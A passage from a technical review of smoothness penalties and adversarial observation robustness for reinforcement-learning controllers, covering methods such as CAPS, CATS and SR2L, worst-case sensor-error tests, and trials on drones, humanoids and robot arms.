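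LunarLander with SAC was the exception. CATS had the best smoothness score (0.196) and the best return (278) of all the methods there, but its actions responded more strongly to sensor errors than those of the spatial methods. This weakness did not show up in the noise-free runs. Ahn and colleagues say the spatial effect depends on how much the sets of possible next states overlap and may weaken where they overlap little.

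They propose adding Gaussian noise to the next state before computing the temporal penalty, and on LunarLander and the pendulum this did make the policies less sensitive. They describe it as an extension of the temporal method, but for small noise it amounts to adding a spatial penalty. If the noise n has standard deviation σ in every direction, then μ(s′ + n) is approximately μ(s′) + J · n, where J is the policy Jacobian at s′. The average penalty becomes

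E ‖μ(s) − μ(s′ + n)‖² ≈ ‖μ(s) − μ(s′)‖² + σ² · ‖J‖²,

where ‖J‖ is the Frobenius norm. The second term penalises sensitivity in every direction, and σ² acts as its coefficient. It also had the usual cost of a spatial penalty, because the return fell as the noise increased.

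## Tests under worst-case sensor errors

Ahn and colleagues tested CATS with random sensor errors. Such errors rarely reveal how badly a controller with many inputs can react, so two penalties published in 2020 train the policy against the worst neighbouring observation instead of a random one.

### Penalising the worst neighbour

Shen and colleagues call their method SR2L, short for "smooth regularized reinforcement learning". Training minimises

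−J + λ · E over s [ max over ŝ in B(s) of D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)) ],

where J is the algorithm's usual objective, B(s) is the perturbation set around the state s, D measures the difference between two actions or action distributions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is a min-max problem: the policy's weights should make the penalty small even for the neighbour that makes it largest. One update works like this:

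1. For each state in the batch, run a gradient search for the neighbour with the largest D. Shen and colleagues take ten steps, each scaled to a fifth of the neighbourhood's radius.
2. Hold these neighbours fixed.
3. Adjust the policy's weights to raise J and lower D.

For a deterministic policy, D is the squared distance between the two actions. Shen and colleagues also tried a variant that smooths the value estimate instead of the policy.

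Zhang and colleagues derived a very similar penalty, the state-adversarial regulariser, from their bound on the loss of value. The bound depends on total variation, which is hard to compute for most distributions. But total variation is never more than √(KL/2), so a low Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) also keeps the bound low. For two Gaussians with the same noise, the terms of KL that compare the noise cancel, which leaves

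KL = ½ Σ (μᵢ(s) − μᵢ(ŝ))² / σᵢ², summed over the components i of the action.

μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of component i. The worst neighbour is therefore the observation whose mean action is furthest from the original mean action, with the difference in each component divided by σᵢ. The Jeffreys divergence in SR2L gives the same expression, so the two penalties differ only in constant factors for Gaussian policies with fixed noise.

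The theorem's guarantee depends on the largest divergence over all states, while the penalty adds up the divergences at the states visited in training. A policy can have a low total and still have a large divergence in one state, so a low penalty does not provide the theorem's guarantee.

Zhang and colleagues search for the worst neighbour using gradient steps with added random noise, which may miss the true maximum. Alternatively, they replace the maximum with an upper bound from linear relaxation, which holds for every observation in the set.

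### How testers choose the errors

Researchers test the finished policies with three main kinds of error:

- *Random errors* come from anywhere in the perturbation set.
- *Deviation-maximising errors* move the action as far as possible from the one the policy would choose with a correct observation. Finding them requires only the policy.
- *Return-minimising errors* lead to actions with the lowest expected future reward. Finding them requires an estimate of how good each action is, or a second policy trained to choose the errors.

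Sensor errors chosen to change the action the most can rank two controllers differently from errors chosen to reduce the return the most, because a large change in action isn't always harmful and small changes can add up. On the earlier one-dimensional plant, the gentle controller (k = 0.3) did better than the stronger one (k = 1.2) under random sensor errors but worse under the most harmful ones. Errors of +0.01 and −0.01 both change the action by the maximum amount, so a tester looking for the largest change could pick either sign. If the tester picks the sign at random at each step, the gentle controller looks better.

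If the reward falls as the state moves away from zero, a tester that minimises return would give every sensor error the same sign for the gentle controller, so that the errors build up. The gentle controller then performs worse than the other one, although each error changes its action only a quarter as much.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast on the Walker task in 2020. When sensor errors were chosen to maximise the change in the controller's actions, an ordinary PPO controller and one trained with their penalty earned nearly equal returns, 4,469 and 4,343. When the errors were chosen to minimise return, the ordinary controller's return fell to 914 and the penalised controller's to 2,168.

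The test result depends heavily on the quality of the value estimate. Sensor errors chosen using the estimate left over from training barely affected the ordinary Walker controller, whose return stayed at 4,589. The test that reduced it to 914 used a new estimate, learned for the finished policy and trained not to change sharply with small changes in action. A high return under attack may therefore mean only that the attack was weak. The measured return is an upper bound on the true worst-case return, just as the largest sampled ratio is a lower bound on a Lipschitz constant.

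### The results of 2020

Shen and colleagues tested SR2L on two simulated robots, Swimmer and Half-Cheetah, with random and deviation-maximising errors. As the errors grew, the return fell more slowly with SR2L's penalty than without it. The tests did not include return-minimising errors, so the results may overstate how well the penalty protects the controller.

Zhang and colleagues ran five tests on each controller, including both kinds of worst-case error. The table shows each controller's return without errors and its lowest return in the five tests. The error limit applies to each sensor reading separately, after normalisation. DDPG is a training algorithm for deterministic policies.

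| Task and algorithm | Error limit | Ordinary | Penalty, gradient search | Penalty, relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 0.075 | 3,168 → 734 | 3,523 → 1,403 | 3,704 → 1,224 |
| Walker, PPO | 0.05 | 4,620 → 914 | 4,912 → 2,468 | 4,487 → 2,076 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 0.075 | 5,271 → 884 | 6,624 → 6,074 | 6,401 → 4,690 |
| Ant, DDPG | 0.2 | 1,487 → 142 | 2,186 → 2,007 | 2,254 → 1,820 |
| Hopper, DDPG | 0.075 | 3,302 → 606 | 3,068 → 1,609 | 3,128 → 1,202 |
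| Inverted pendulum, DDPG | 0.3 | 1,000 → 92 | 1,000 → 423 | 1,000 → 1,000 |
| Reacher, DDPG | 1.5 | −4.4 → −27.9 | −5.4 → −12.1 | −5.2 → −12.4 |
| Walker, DDPG | 0.05 | 1,870 → 790 | 3,318 → 1,210 | 4,540 → 1,986 |

The penalty improved the worst result on every task, usually with little or no loss of return when there were no sensor errors. Relaxation gives the stronger guarantee during training, but the gradient search did better in all three PPO comparisons. With either method, the return on Hopper still fell by about half or more.

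The DDPG figures describe the median controller of 11 training runs. For PPO, the researchers trained at least 15 controllers with and without the penalty, and most of the penalised ones did better under attack. Training on falsified observations without the penalty is simpler, but it failed badly with PPO. On Hopper, these controllers had a return of at most 174 even without sensor errors.

They also tested agents that play Atari games from images, where each pixel could change by one grey level (1/255 of its range), too little for a person to notice. Attacks within this limit lowered an ordinary agent's Pong score from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst. For discrete actions, the penalty requires the best action to keep its lead over the others at every allowed observation, and agents trained this way with relaxation still scored 21 under attack. They also used the relaxation to prove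 that no allowed error could have changed any action in the recorded Pong games. In RoadRunner, the attack did not lower the score either, but the proof covered only 47.5% of the actions.

### Learned adversaries

A year later, Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained a neural network to choose the errors (*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, 2021). The network observes the true state and outputs an error within the limits, and its reward is the negative of the controller's reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train this network without access to the controller's weights or gradients.

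This adversary produced lower returns than all five older tests on every robot. The strongest older test had left an ordinary Ant controller with a return of 268, meaning the robot had almost stopped. The learned adversary lowered the return to −872 by making the robot run backwards. It also lowered the return of the penalised Walker controller to 2,908, compared with 3,668 under the strongest older test.

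A small example in the same paper shows that smoothing the network can't solve the whole problem. An agent moves on a grid with a goal and several traps, and the adversary can report a neighbouring cell instead of the true one. The agent's policy is a table of the best action for each cell, so it has no neural network that could be oversensitive to small changes. The adversary can still repeatedly lead the agent into a trap. A policy that uses only eight memory states to track past observations and actions avoids nearly all of the damage.

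The researchers therefore proposed alternating between training the adversary against a fixed controller and training the controller against a fixed adversary. The controller has a memory, because a sequence of observations contains more information about the true state than any single one. The table shows the return without errors and the lowest return in six tests, including one with the learned adversary. Each entry is for the median controller of 21 training runs. The error limits were 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker and 0.15 for the other two.

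| Robot | Ordinary | Penalty only | Alternating, with memory | Alternating, with memory and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 → 636 | 3,705 → 1,076 | 3,487 → 1,224 | 3,291 → 1,772 |
| Walker | 4,472 → 1,086 | 4,487 → 2,908 | 3,920 → 3,219 | 3,842 → 3,239 |
| Ant | 5,687 → −872 | 4,292 → 2,511 | 5,612 → 716 | 5,359 → 3,765 |
| Half-Cheetah | 7,117 → −660 | 3,632 → 3,028 | 5,766 → 2,485 | 6,157 → 4,806 |

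Combining the penalty with the adversary worked best on every robot, although its lead on Walker was negligible. The penalty contributed most on Ant, which has 111 sensor readings. Used alone, it roughly halved Half-Cheetah's return without sensor errors. On Hopper, no penalty strength matched alternating training with the adversary, and the strongest setting lowered the return without sensor errors to 1,436.

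Memory helped only when controllers also trained against the adversary. Ordinary controllers with memory fell to −513 on Ant and −886 on Half-Cheetah. Alternating training without memory was also less effective than the penalty. It scored lower on both Hopper (976 compared with 1,076) and Walker (2,213 compared with 2,908), although Zhang and colleagues write that it did better on these two tasks.

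Later work is less favourable to penalties. In the imitation-learning tests by Wu and colleagues, SR2L hardly improved worst-case performance, unlike a limit on the network's Lipschitz constant. In *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, Nie, Ji and colleagues also argue for building the limit into the network, because a smoothness penalty can reduce performance, especially when the errors are large. The 2026 noise tests of CATS used only random errors, so they don't show how well it would resist a learned adversary.

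### Changes outside the training set

All these methods protect against errors in one perturbation set, usually a small box around the true observation. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) tested Atari agents with changes outside that box: altered brightness and contrast, blur, compression artefacts, small rotations, one- or two-pixel shifts, and slight perspective changes. She compared ordinary agents with those trained using the state-adversarial penalty or RADIAL, a related method that uses interval bounds.

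Her main result is that, when she varied the size of each change, the ordinary agents withstood a wider range of changes in brightness, compression, rotation and contrast than the adversarially trained ones. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness of every pixel made the adversarially trained policy collapse but had a negligible effect on the ordinary one. If the pixel values run from 0 to 255, as seems likely from these numbers, the changes were about 3 to 20 times the limit used in training.

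Korkmaz attributes this to spatial frequency. Errors computed to fool a network mostly add fine detail to the image, whereas changes in brightness and contrast affect its coarse structure. Training a policy to resist these errors may therefore leave it more vulnerable to coarse changes.

The guarantee covers only observations inside the box, so these results are consistent with it, but they show that it implies little about observations outside the box. Moving an image by one pixel hardly changes what a person sees, yet it can change a pixel at the edge of a bright object by almost its full range, which can put the image outside the box. A policy can also satisfy the guarantee by keeping its action constant within the box and switching just outside it. A description of a policy as "certified robust" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the perturbation set.

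Other results from Korkmaz give good reason to doubt the broader conclusion that adversarial training makes agents less robust. She also compared the agents at fixed settings, with six changes in each of two games. The state-adversarial agents lost a smaller share of their score than the ordinary ones in five of the twelve comparisons, a larger share in four and the same share in three. Most of the differences were tiny because nearly every agent's score collapsed. The large exception was blur in the game BankHeist, where the state-adversarial agent lost 0.3% of its score and the ordinary one lost 98.3%. However, she had chosen these settings in tests on ordinary agents, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

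A different kind of test also supports this reply. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) used Overcooked, a game in which the agent controls two cooks. They changed the kitchen itself, rather than falsifying the observation, by adding up to three objects, such as an onion on a counter, before the game began. Agents trained with RADIAL against input errors of at most 1/255 scored higher than ordinary agents under the most harmful changes in five of six kitchens, though in one of the five the difference was within the margin of error.

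The protection was weak, however. In the Cross kitchen, the ordinary agent's score fell from 400 to 5 and the RADIAL agent's from 288 to 51. The RADIAL agent also scored lower than the ordinary agent in all six unmodified kitchens.

Training on the relevant changes worked much better. Wang and Liu first taught an existing agent to act in altered kitchens much as it had in the original one, then continued its training on a mixture of both. In Cross, the agent scored 460 without changes and 196 under attack. The practical response to Korkmaz's finding is probably to choose perturbation sets that match the expected faults and to test with several of them. This is easier for a robot with a few sensors of known accuracy than for one that uses a camera.

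### Power grids and the EU AI Act

Such tests also have a regulatory use. The European Union's AI Act requires robustness in high-risk uses, and its Article 15 covers inputs designed to make a model err. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) argue that the Act doesn't explain how to measure robustness, and propose a method for power grids. In their use case, an AI system recommends actions to relieve overloaded lines, such as reconnecting a line at a substation, and a human dispatcher decides whether to take them.

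They leave the simulated grid unchanged and falsify only the measurements that the AI system receives, in three ways:

- *Random faults* set one measurement to zero or multiply it by a random factor, and last half an hour on average.
- *A gradient search* changes measurements by up to 10% at every step to make the best action look worse. The researchers cite earlier work that found changes of this size undetectable by the grid's usual checks.
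- *A learned adversary* chooses when and how to interfere so as to lower the long-term reward.

To measure behaviour, the researchers count how often the recommendation changes and score the similarity of the new one to the old from 0 to 1, based on the switches and substations involved. To measure performance, they record the total reward and the time until the grid fails. They also measure recovery, for example how long the reward takes to return to normal.

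The method was tested on a published AI agent in a standard test network with 14 connection points, and the results were averaged over 35 runs.

| Source of errors | Recommendations changed per 1,000 steps | Similarity of changed recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 40% chance of a new fault per step | 14.8 | 0.005 |
| Random, new fault at every step | 33.7 | 0.004 |
| Gradient search | 1.7 | 0.240 |
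| Learned adversary | 53.4 | 0.025 |

The agent mostly kept more than 90% of its normal reward and survival time under random faults and the gradient search, except when a new fault occurred at every step. Both fell below 30% of normal under the learned adversary. Random faults with a 40% chance per step changed about nine times as many recommended actions as the gradient search, so the number of changes again predicted the damage poorly.

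The gradient search had to stay within 10%, while the learned adversary could also replace measurements with zero or a very large number. Comparing them therefore doesn't show how much of the damage came from better timing and how much from larger errors.

Tjhay and colleagues leave it to future work with grid operators to decide which values would make a system safe enough to certify.

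## Evidence from physical robots

Most of the controllers discussed so far ran in simulators, where motors usually respond to commands immediately and sensors have only the noise the tester adds. On a real machine, sensor readings arrive late and their errors drift, and motors have limited torque, heat up and wear out.

The limits of real motors matter most when a controller's commands change rapidly. Chen, He and colleagues (2024) explain in *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* that simulated motors are nearly ideal, so training can produce policies that jump between extreme commands no real motor could follow. Suppose a controller acts 50 times a second and reverses its command at every step, which makes a 25-hertz signal, and the motor's response starts to fade at 5 hertz. If the motor behaves like a simple lag, it reproduces about a fifth of the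 commanded movement, more than a fifth of a cycle late. Corrections that arrive this late can sustain an oscillation that never appeared in the simulator. The motor also draws current as it responds to these commands, and the heat in its windings grows with the square of the current.

Hardware trials are slow and can break the robot, so researchers run few of them, often with one trained policy per method. The policies they compare also tend to differ in ways other than smoothness.

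### Drone flights with CAPS

Mysore and colleagues compared their drone controllers with Neuroflight, the earlier neural controller with the overheating motors, and a tuned PID controller. Neuroflight had no smoothness penalty in its training loss, but its designers had tried to achieve smooth control through an elaborate reward. PID controllers are the conventional kind, and respond to the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. The table shows the results in real flight. The ± values show the spread over ten separately trained controllers.

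| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) | Smoothness score × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.4 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 |
| Temporal penalty only | 7.82 ± 2.42 | 7.59 ± 2.24 | 1.10 ± 0.32 |
| Spatial penalty only | 14.85 ± 6.85 | 4.59 ± 2.70 | 0.37 ± 0.22 |
| Both (CAPS) | 9.28 ± 2.31 | 4.86 ± 2.32 | 0.16 ± 0.02 |

The CAPS controllers drew 79% less current than Neuroflight and 40% less than the PID controller. But their tracking error was nearly twice that of either, so some of the reduction probably came from gentler flying. The controllers with only the spatial penalty tracked worst and drew the least current.

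Neuroflight used the same training algorithm and network design as CAPS but a different reward, so the 79% reflects both the penalty and the simpler reward. Neuroflight's figures also come from a single controller, its developers' best, and Mysore and colleagues describe the flights on their project page as "similar", not identical. The comparison lacks a controller trained with the simpler reward and no penalty. In simulation, such controllers tracked about as well as the CAPS ones but with much more motor activity, and the researchers thought them unlikely to be safe to fly.

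Adding the spatial term to the temporal one cut the smoothness score by 85% and the current by 36%, while the ranges of tracking error with and without it overlapped. This supports the expectation that temporal smoothness alone is not enough when the simulator models the robot imperfectly. All the CAPS controllers were fit to fly, compared with only a handful of those trained with Neuroflight's method. This difference may matter more than the reduction in current to an engineer who has to retrain a controller.

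### Humanoid walking with a gradient penalty

Chen and colleagues trained walking policies for humanoid robots by maximising

J(π) − λ · E ‖∇ₛ log π(a|s)‖²,

where J is the usual return, λ is the strength of the penalty, and the average covers the states and actions recorded during training. They started from a strict limit on the largest gradient over all states and actions. Because nobody can compute that maximum in practice, they replaced it with an average, and then replaced the limit with a penalty of fixed strength. The finished policy therefore has no guaranteed Lipschitz limit, although they call the method "Lipschitz-constrained policies".

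For a Gaussian policy with mean action μ(s) and the same standard deviation σ in every state and for every motor, the gradient is Jᵀ(a − μ(s))/σ², where J now stands for the policy Jacobian. Averaging its squared length over the random actions gives

‖J‖² / σ²,

with the Frobenius norm. Training can therefore also lower this penalty by raising σ, which leaves the mean action as sensitive as before.

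In simulation, Chen and colleagues measured *action jitter*, the average size of the action's third derivative:

| Method | Action jitter | Task return |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 42.19 | 28.87 |
| Low-pass filter | 7.86 | 24.98 |
| Smoothness terms in the reward | 5.74 | 26.56 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.002 | 3.21 | 26.03 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.17 | 16.11 |

The strongest penalty made the robots sluggish. Jitter depended on which inputs the penalty covered. These policies receive past observations as well as the current one, and when the penalty covered only the current one, jitter rose from 3.21 to 7.16 because the policy could still react sharply to the past ones.

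They then ran the policies on four robots: the Fourier GR1T1 and GR1T2 (which share a mechanical structure), the Unitree H1, and the Berkeley Humanoid, which is only 0.85 metres tall. The hardware figures come from three separately trained policies, each run for ten seconds on each surface. The table gives their action jitter, along with the result from a second simulator that was not used in training.

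| Robot | Second simulator | Smooth floor | Soft floor | Rough floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier GR1 | 1.47 ± 0.43 | 1.12 ± 0.16 | 1.18 ± 0.17 | 1.18 ± 0.22 |
| Unitree H1 | 0.44 ± 0.03 | 1.11 ± 0.07 | 1.18 ± 0.09 | 1.20 ± 0.09 |
| Berkeley Humanoid | 1.77 ± 0.32 | 1.56 ± 0.10 | 1.66 ± 0.03 | 1.63 ± 0.11 |

Jitter hardly changed with the surface, but on the real H1 it was about two and a half times as high as in the second simulator. On the other two robots it was slightly lower than in that simulator. The absolute values are hard to interpret. The study reports joint jitter of 0.10 to 0.28 radians per second cubed on the real robots, but a joint that swings 0.3 radians to either side once a second averages about 47 in that unit, so the figures must include some scaling.

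The hardware tests included only policies trained with the penalty. They show that these policies can walk on several robots, but they can't show whether the penalty helped.

An independent comparison in simulation was less favourable to the gradient penalty. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues, 2026) compared the penalty with well-chosen smoothness rewards on the Unitree G1, another humanoid. The rate of action change in the upper body was almost the same (1.76 radians per second with the penalty and 1.72 with the rewards), but in the lower body the penalty did clearly worse (8.75 compared with 5.92). Researchers still use the penalty. *DAMP* (2026), for example, adds it when training a humanoid to walk with noisy observations.

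### Spectral normalisation to save memory

Training with a gradient penalty takes more memory because the program has to differentiate the policy with respect to its inputs, then differentiate the result with respect to the network's weights, storing more intermediate values. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2025) replaces the penalty with spectral normalisation, which rescales the weight matrices directly. This avoids the second differentiation, so training needs less graphics memory. Spectral normalisation also guarantees a Lipschitz limit, unlike the averaged penalty.

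Shin and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on hardware. Motors were again the concern, because many simulators assume that a motor can follow commands of any frequency. Limiting the policy's sensitivity is meant to keep high frequencies out of its commands.

### Limits derived from compliance

A single Lipschitz limit treats all changes in the action alike. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (He and Nakamura, 2026) starts instead from how stiff the robot should feel when pushed. Compliance is the inverse of stiffness, so a compliant hand yields easily.

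On their robot, the policy outputs target angles for the joints, and a simple low-level controller turns the gap between target and actual angle into torque. If a push moves a joint, the low-level controller resists. But the policy also observes the movement and may shift the target. For one joint, the resulting stiffness is

K_p · (1 − αJ),

where K_p is the stiffness of the low-level controller, α scales the policy's output (0.25 on their robot) and J is the slope of the output with respect to the joint's angle.

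With K_p = 100 newton-metres per radian, a policy that does not respond to the push has J = 0, and the stiffness is 100. If J = 2, the target moves with the push and the stiffness falls to 50. If J = −2, the target moves against the push and the stiffness rises to 150. A Lipschitz limit of 2 allows all three. Tightening the limit towards zero forces the stiffness towards 100 and cannot push it below 100. Keeping the stiffness below 60 requires J above 1.6, so the policy must be more sensitive to the push, and its target must move in the same direction as the push.

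For a robot with many joints, J is a matrix and the limits depend on direction. One setting allows the robot's centre of mass a stiffness of up to 200 newtons per metre horizontally and 20,000 vertically. The method uses the robot's current posture and which feet are on the ground to convert these limits into limits for the joints, and penalises only the amount by which the controller exceeds them.

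The published condition seems to contain an error, because for a single joint it limits the stiffness to the square root of the intended maximum, which has the wrong units. The stiffness can also exceed the stated limit. When He and Nakamura pulled a simulated hand down with a force of 40 newtons, lowering the limit from 1,000 to 200 newtons per metre reduced the stiffness from about 1,000 to about 400, twice the new limit.

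Two tests on the physical G1 compared the new method with a baseline that had no Lipschitz penalty. In one, a 2.5-kilogram weight was tied to the robot's hand and dropped. In the other, the robot stepped in place with soft pads under its feet.

| Measurement | Baseline | Compliance-derived limit |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the hand to settle | 2.4 s | 1.2 s |
| High-frequency hand movement (relative) | 10 | 1 |
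| Typical rotation rate while stepping | 0.472 | 0.247 |
| Typical horizontal acceleration while stepping | 4.859 | 3.885 |

The paper reports neither the number of trials nor any measure of spread for these results. The baseline also had only weak smoothing, because the researchers had cut the reward's penalties on joint speed, acceleration and torque to a tenth of their original weight. They tested a policy with a single Lipschitz limit only in simulation, so the hardware tests don't show whether direction-dependent limits derived from compliance work better than a single limit. In simulation, the direction-dependent limits gave lower action jitter than the single limit (3.03 to 3.19 compared with 3.52, in units of 10⁴) but higher jitter in joint velocity (1.84 to 2.03 compared with 1.74, in units of 10⁵). The baseline had the highest action jitter and the lowest joint-velocity jitter.

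### Robot-arm trials of CATS

Ahn and colleagues tested CATS on a Franka Research 3 robot arm. In the Reach task, the hand had to stay within 5 or 10 centimetres of a target for one second. In Place Cube, it had to put down a cube it was already holding, within 5 centimetres of a target. The policies received camera images, joint readings and the target's coordinates.

For each method, several policies were trained with PPO, and the one with the best 5-centimetre success rate in simulation was run on 36 real Reach targets and 10 Place Cube targets. Simulation figures are averages over all the trained policies. The ± values for the robot are standard errors.

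| Measurement | No penalty | CAPS | CATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach within 5 cm, simulation | 88.5% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Reach within 5 cm, robot | 2.8 ± 2.7% | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 16.7 ± 6.2% |
| Reach within 10 cm, robot | 8.3 ± 4.6% | 50.0 ± 8.3% | 72.2 ± 7.5% |
| Reach smoothness score, robot | 6.104 | 0.081 | 0.105 |
| Place Cube, simulation | 99.3% | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| Place Cube, robot | 40.0 ± 15.5% | 60.0 ± 15.5% | 50.0 ± 15.8% |

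At 10 centimetres, the policy without a penalty succeeded in 3 of 36 trials, CAPS in 18 and CATS in 26. Both smoothed policies were clearly better than the unsmoothed one. The 5-centimetre results are much less certain because the three policies succeeded only one, zero and six times, respectively. If CATS and the unsmoothed policy were equally good, a split at least as uneven as six to one would occur about one time in ten. The standard error of zero for CAPS is misleading, because a policy with a true success rate of 8% would fail all 36 trials about one time in twenty. On Place Cube, the methods differ by only one or two cubes, which is not evidence that any method is better than another.

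Most of the gap between simulation and reality also remained after smoothing. The success rate of CATS within 5 centimetres fell from 100% in simulation to 16.7% on the physical robot, and on Place Cube every method lost at least a third of its successes. Differences between real and simulated camera images may be part of the reason, since the researchers did not vary the simulator's conditions during training.

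### Whether smoothness caused the improvement

The arm trials are the strongest evidence for a causal effect, because the methods shared the same training algorithm, rewards and safety measures on the robot. The failures are also consistent with a causal effect. Without a penalty, the arm swung more widely than in simulation and could not stay near the target, which Reach requires and Place Cube does not. But the trials tested only one policy per method on the robot, so differences between training runs could explain part of the gap. CAPS also reached fewer targets than CATS despite a better smoothness score, so success did not depend on smoothness alone.

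Panchal and colleagues controlled the test conditions more carefully. They ran three methods on a real G1 with the same walking trajectories, three times each, and measured rotation at the head, torso and wrist on five kinds of ground. Their method sets separate limits for the upper and lower body on speed, acceleration, torque and rate of command change. The upper body's rate of action change was 0.10 radians per second with this method and 0.25 with smoothness rewards. But the method also limited the arms' speed and force, so the steadier walking may come from the arms moving less and not from a policy that is less sensitive to changes in its sensor readings. On gravel, the torso's rotation rate was 0.49 ± 0.26 with their method and 0.58 ± 0.37 with smoothness rewards, a difference that is uncertain with only three runs.

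A better experiment would change only the strength of the penalty. Researchers would train perhaps ten policies at each of several strengths, with the same rewards and training time, and run them through the same commands in random order. They would measure task performance and how much a known sensor error changes each policy's action. They could then add artificial noise to the real sensor readings. If the penalty helps by making policies less sensitive to noise, its benefit should grow as the noise increases.

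Researchers also need to distinguish smooth control from control that is merely gentle. For the drone, they could retune the PID controller until its tracking error matched CAPS's 9 degrees per second, then compare the two controllers' currents.

Such experiments need many more trials than these studies ran. Distinguishing success rates of 50% and 72% with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 72 trials per method, twice as many as in the Reach test. Distinguishing the 50% and 60% seen on Place Cube takes about 385 per method. Those trials should also be spread over several trained policies per method.

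## When a good smoothness score misleads

The drone and humanoid trials didn't establish whether some robots moved more smoothly or simply moved less. A smoothness score can't distinguish between the two, because a robot can most easily get a perfect score by doing nothing.

### Controllers that do nothing

A constant policy has the best possible Lipschitz constant and smoothness score, both zero. But if the pendulum starts at rest at the bottom and the torque is always zero, the reward at each step is −π², or about −9.87. The return over 200 steps is then about −1,974, while good controllers average about −149.

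A smoothness score therefore needs to be read alongside a measure of performance from the same runs. Kobayashi and Yamanaka test each policy for 100 runs with observation noise and report the return, the smoothness and the size of the actions. The size of the actions helps show whether a policy has stopped making needless changes or has just become weak. Comparing the returns of equally smooth policies also helps.

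Failure can also raise a smoothness score. *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success* (Bassi, 2026) examined smoothness measures that engineers use to select demonstrations for training. One measure, trajectory-envelope distance, is the average gap between a robot's path and a smoothed copy of it. Among 3,900 machine-generated attempts at moving a can, 716 succeeded. When a success was paired at random with a failure, the success scored as smoother only 37.6% of the time. In failed attempts the arm tended to hover with small movements, which a smooth curve fits easily, whereas grasping the can took larger and more abrupt movements. Policies trained on the attempts that scored as smoothest succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 36% for policies trained on a random selection of the same size.

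The direction of the error depends on the measure, since average jerk gave the success the better score in 70.6% of pairs. These results come from one task, and Bassi had to rebuild the envelope measure from its published description.

Run length affects the smoothness score and can distort other measures too. On human demonstrations of the same task, a frequency-based measure distinguished skilled from unskilled operators in 95.2% of pairs, but run length alone did so in 95.7%. Among 40 runs of similar length, the frequency-based measure's accuracy fell to 62.8%, while jerk's rose from 58.4% to 89.6%.

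Some tasks, such as hammering a block, require a robot's joints to reverse direction, and a fair smoothness score shouldn't penalise those reversals. *Prism-GRPO* (2026) counts reversals and, for such tasks, subtracts the median count among successful runs, so that only the excess is treated as oscillation.

### Passing an obstacle on the left or right

Suppose a vehicle drives towards an obstacle in the middle of the road. It should pass on the left if it starts in the left half of the road, and on the right if it starts in the right half. A continuous policy can't jump from steering left to steering right, so it steers almost straight ahead from some starting position near the middle.

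Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if the best routes around an obstacle pass on both sides, no continuous policy can follow all of them. A continuous policy can still avoid the obstacle by always passing on the same side, but this means taking a detour. They also prove that if the possible starting positions surround the obstacle and the goal region has no hole, no continuous policy is safe from every start. Such a policy would have to shrink a closed loop of starting positions into the goal region without crossing the obstacle, which is impossible.

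A low Lipschitz limit makes the dangerous strip wider. Let the policy set the vehicle's sideways speed, with a Lipschitz constant of K per second with respect to sideways position. In T seconds, the distance between two runs grows by at most a factor of e^(KT). Runs that pass a 1-metre obstacle on opposite sides end up at least 1 metre apart, so they must have started at least e^(−KT) metres apart. Every start in the gap between them leads to a collision. If the vehicle reaches the obstacle after 5 seconds, the gap is at least

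- 8.2 cm for K = 0.5
- 6.7 mm for K = 1
- 0.045 mm for K = 2.

On a road 2 metres wide, about one random start in 44,000 would fall in a gap of 0.045 mm. In simulations by Zou and colleagues, a continuous policy appeared safe from random starts and had about the same average return as their own discontinuous policy. Starting the vehicle exactly at the centre and 1 centimetre to either side exposed the continuous policy's failure. On a real wheeled robot moving at 0.3 metres per second, a continuous policy avoided the obstacle when started from the sides but hit it when started from the centre.

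### The fastest way to stop

Minimum-time control needs jumps in the action even when there are no obstacles. Suppose a cart moves along a line with an acceleration u between −1 and 1 and must stop at x = 0 as soon as possible. The best policy accelerates fully in one direction and then fully in the other, switching on the curve x = −½ · v · |v|, where v is the velocity. From rest at x = 1, the cart accelerates towards the target for one second, then brakes for one second and stops there.

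States on opposite sides of the curve get actions that differ by 2, however close together they are. The smooth alternative u = −x − 2v has a Lipschitz constant of 2.2. It starts with the same full acceleration but takes 6.6 seconds to come within 0.01 of the target.

Without sensor noise, the action reverses only once in the fastest run, so the average change in action per step is small. But while the cart brakes, its state moves along the switching curve, so small sensor errors can put the measured state on either side of the curve and make the action flip back and forth.

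Learned controllers may face a milder version of this trade-off. Kwak and Hwang suspect that their method lowered the return on Hopper because it smoothed too much where the robot needs to change its actions rapidly.

### Systems that no continuous policy can stabilise

For some machines, no continuous policy can reach the target reliably even with no obstacle and no time limit. Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, illustrates this with a shopping cart that rolls forwards and backwards and turns, but can't slide sideways. Its position is (x₁, x₂), its heading is θ, and the controller sets its speed u₁ and its turning rate u₂:

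dx₁/dt = u₁ · cos θ, dx₂/dt = u₁ · sin θ, dθ/dt = u₂.

The task is to park at the origin with a heading of zero. *Brockett's condition* is a test for any system dx/dt = f(x, u). If a continuous policy brings all nearby states to the target and keeps them there, then for every small enough velocity z, some state x near the target and some action u must satisfy f(x, u) = z.

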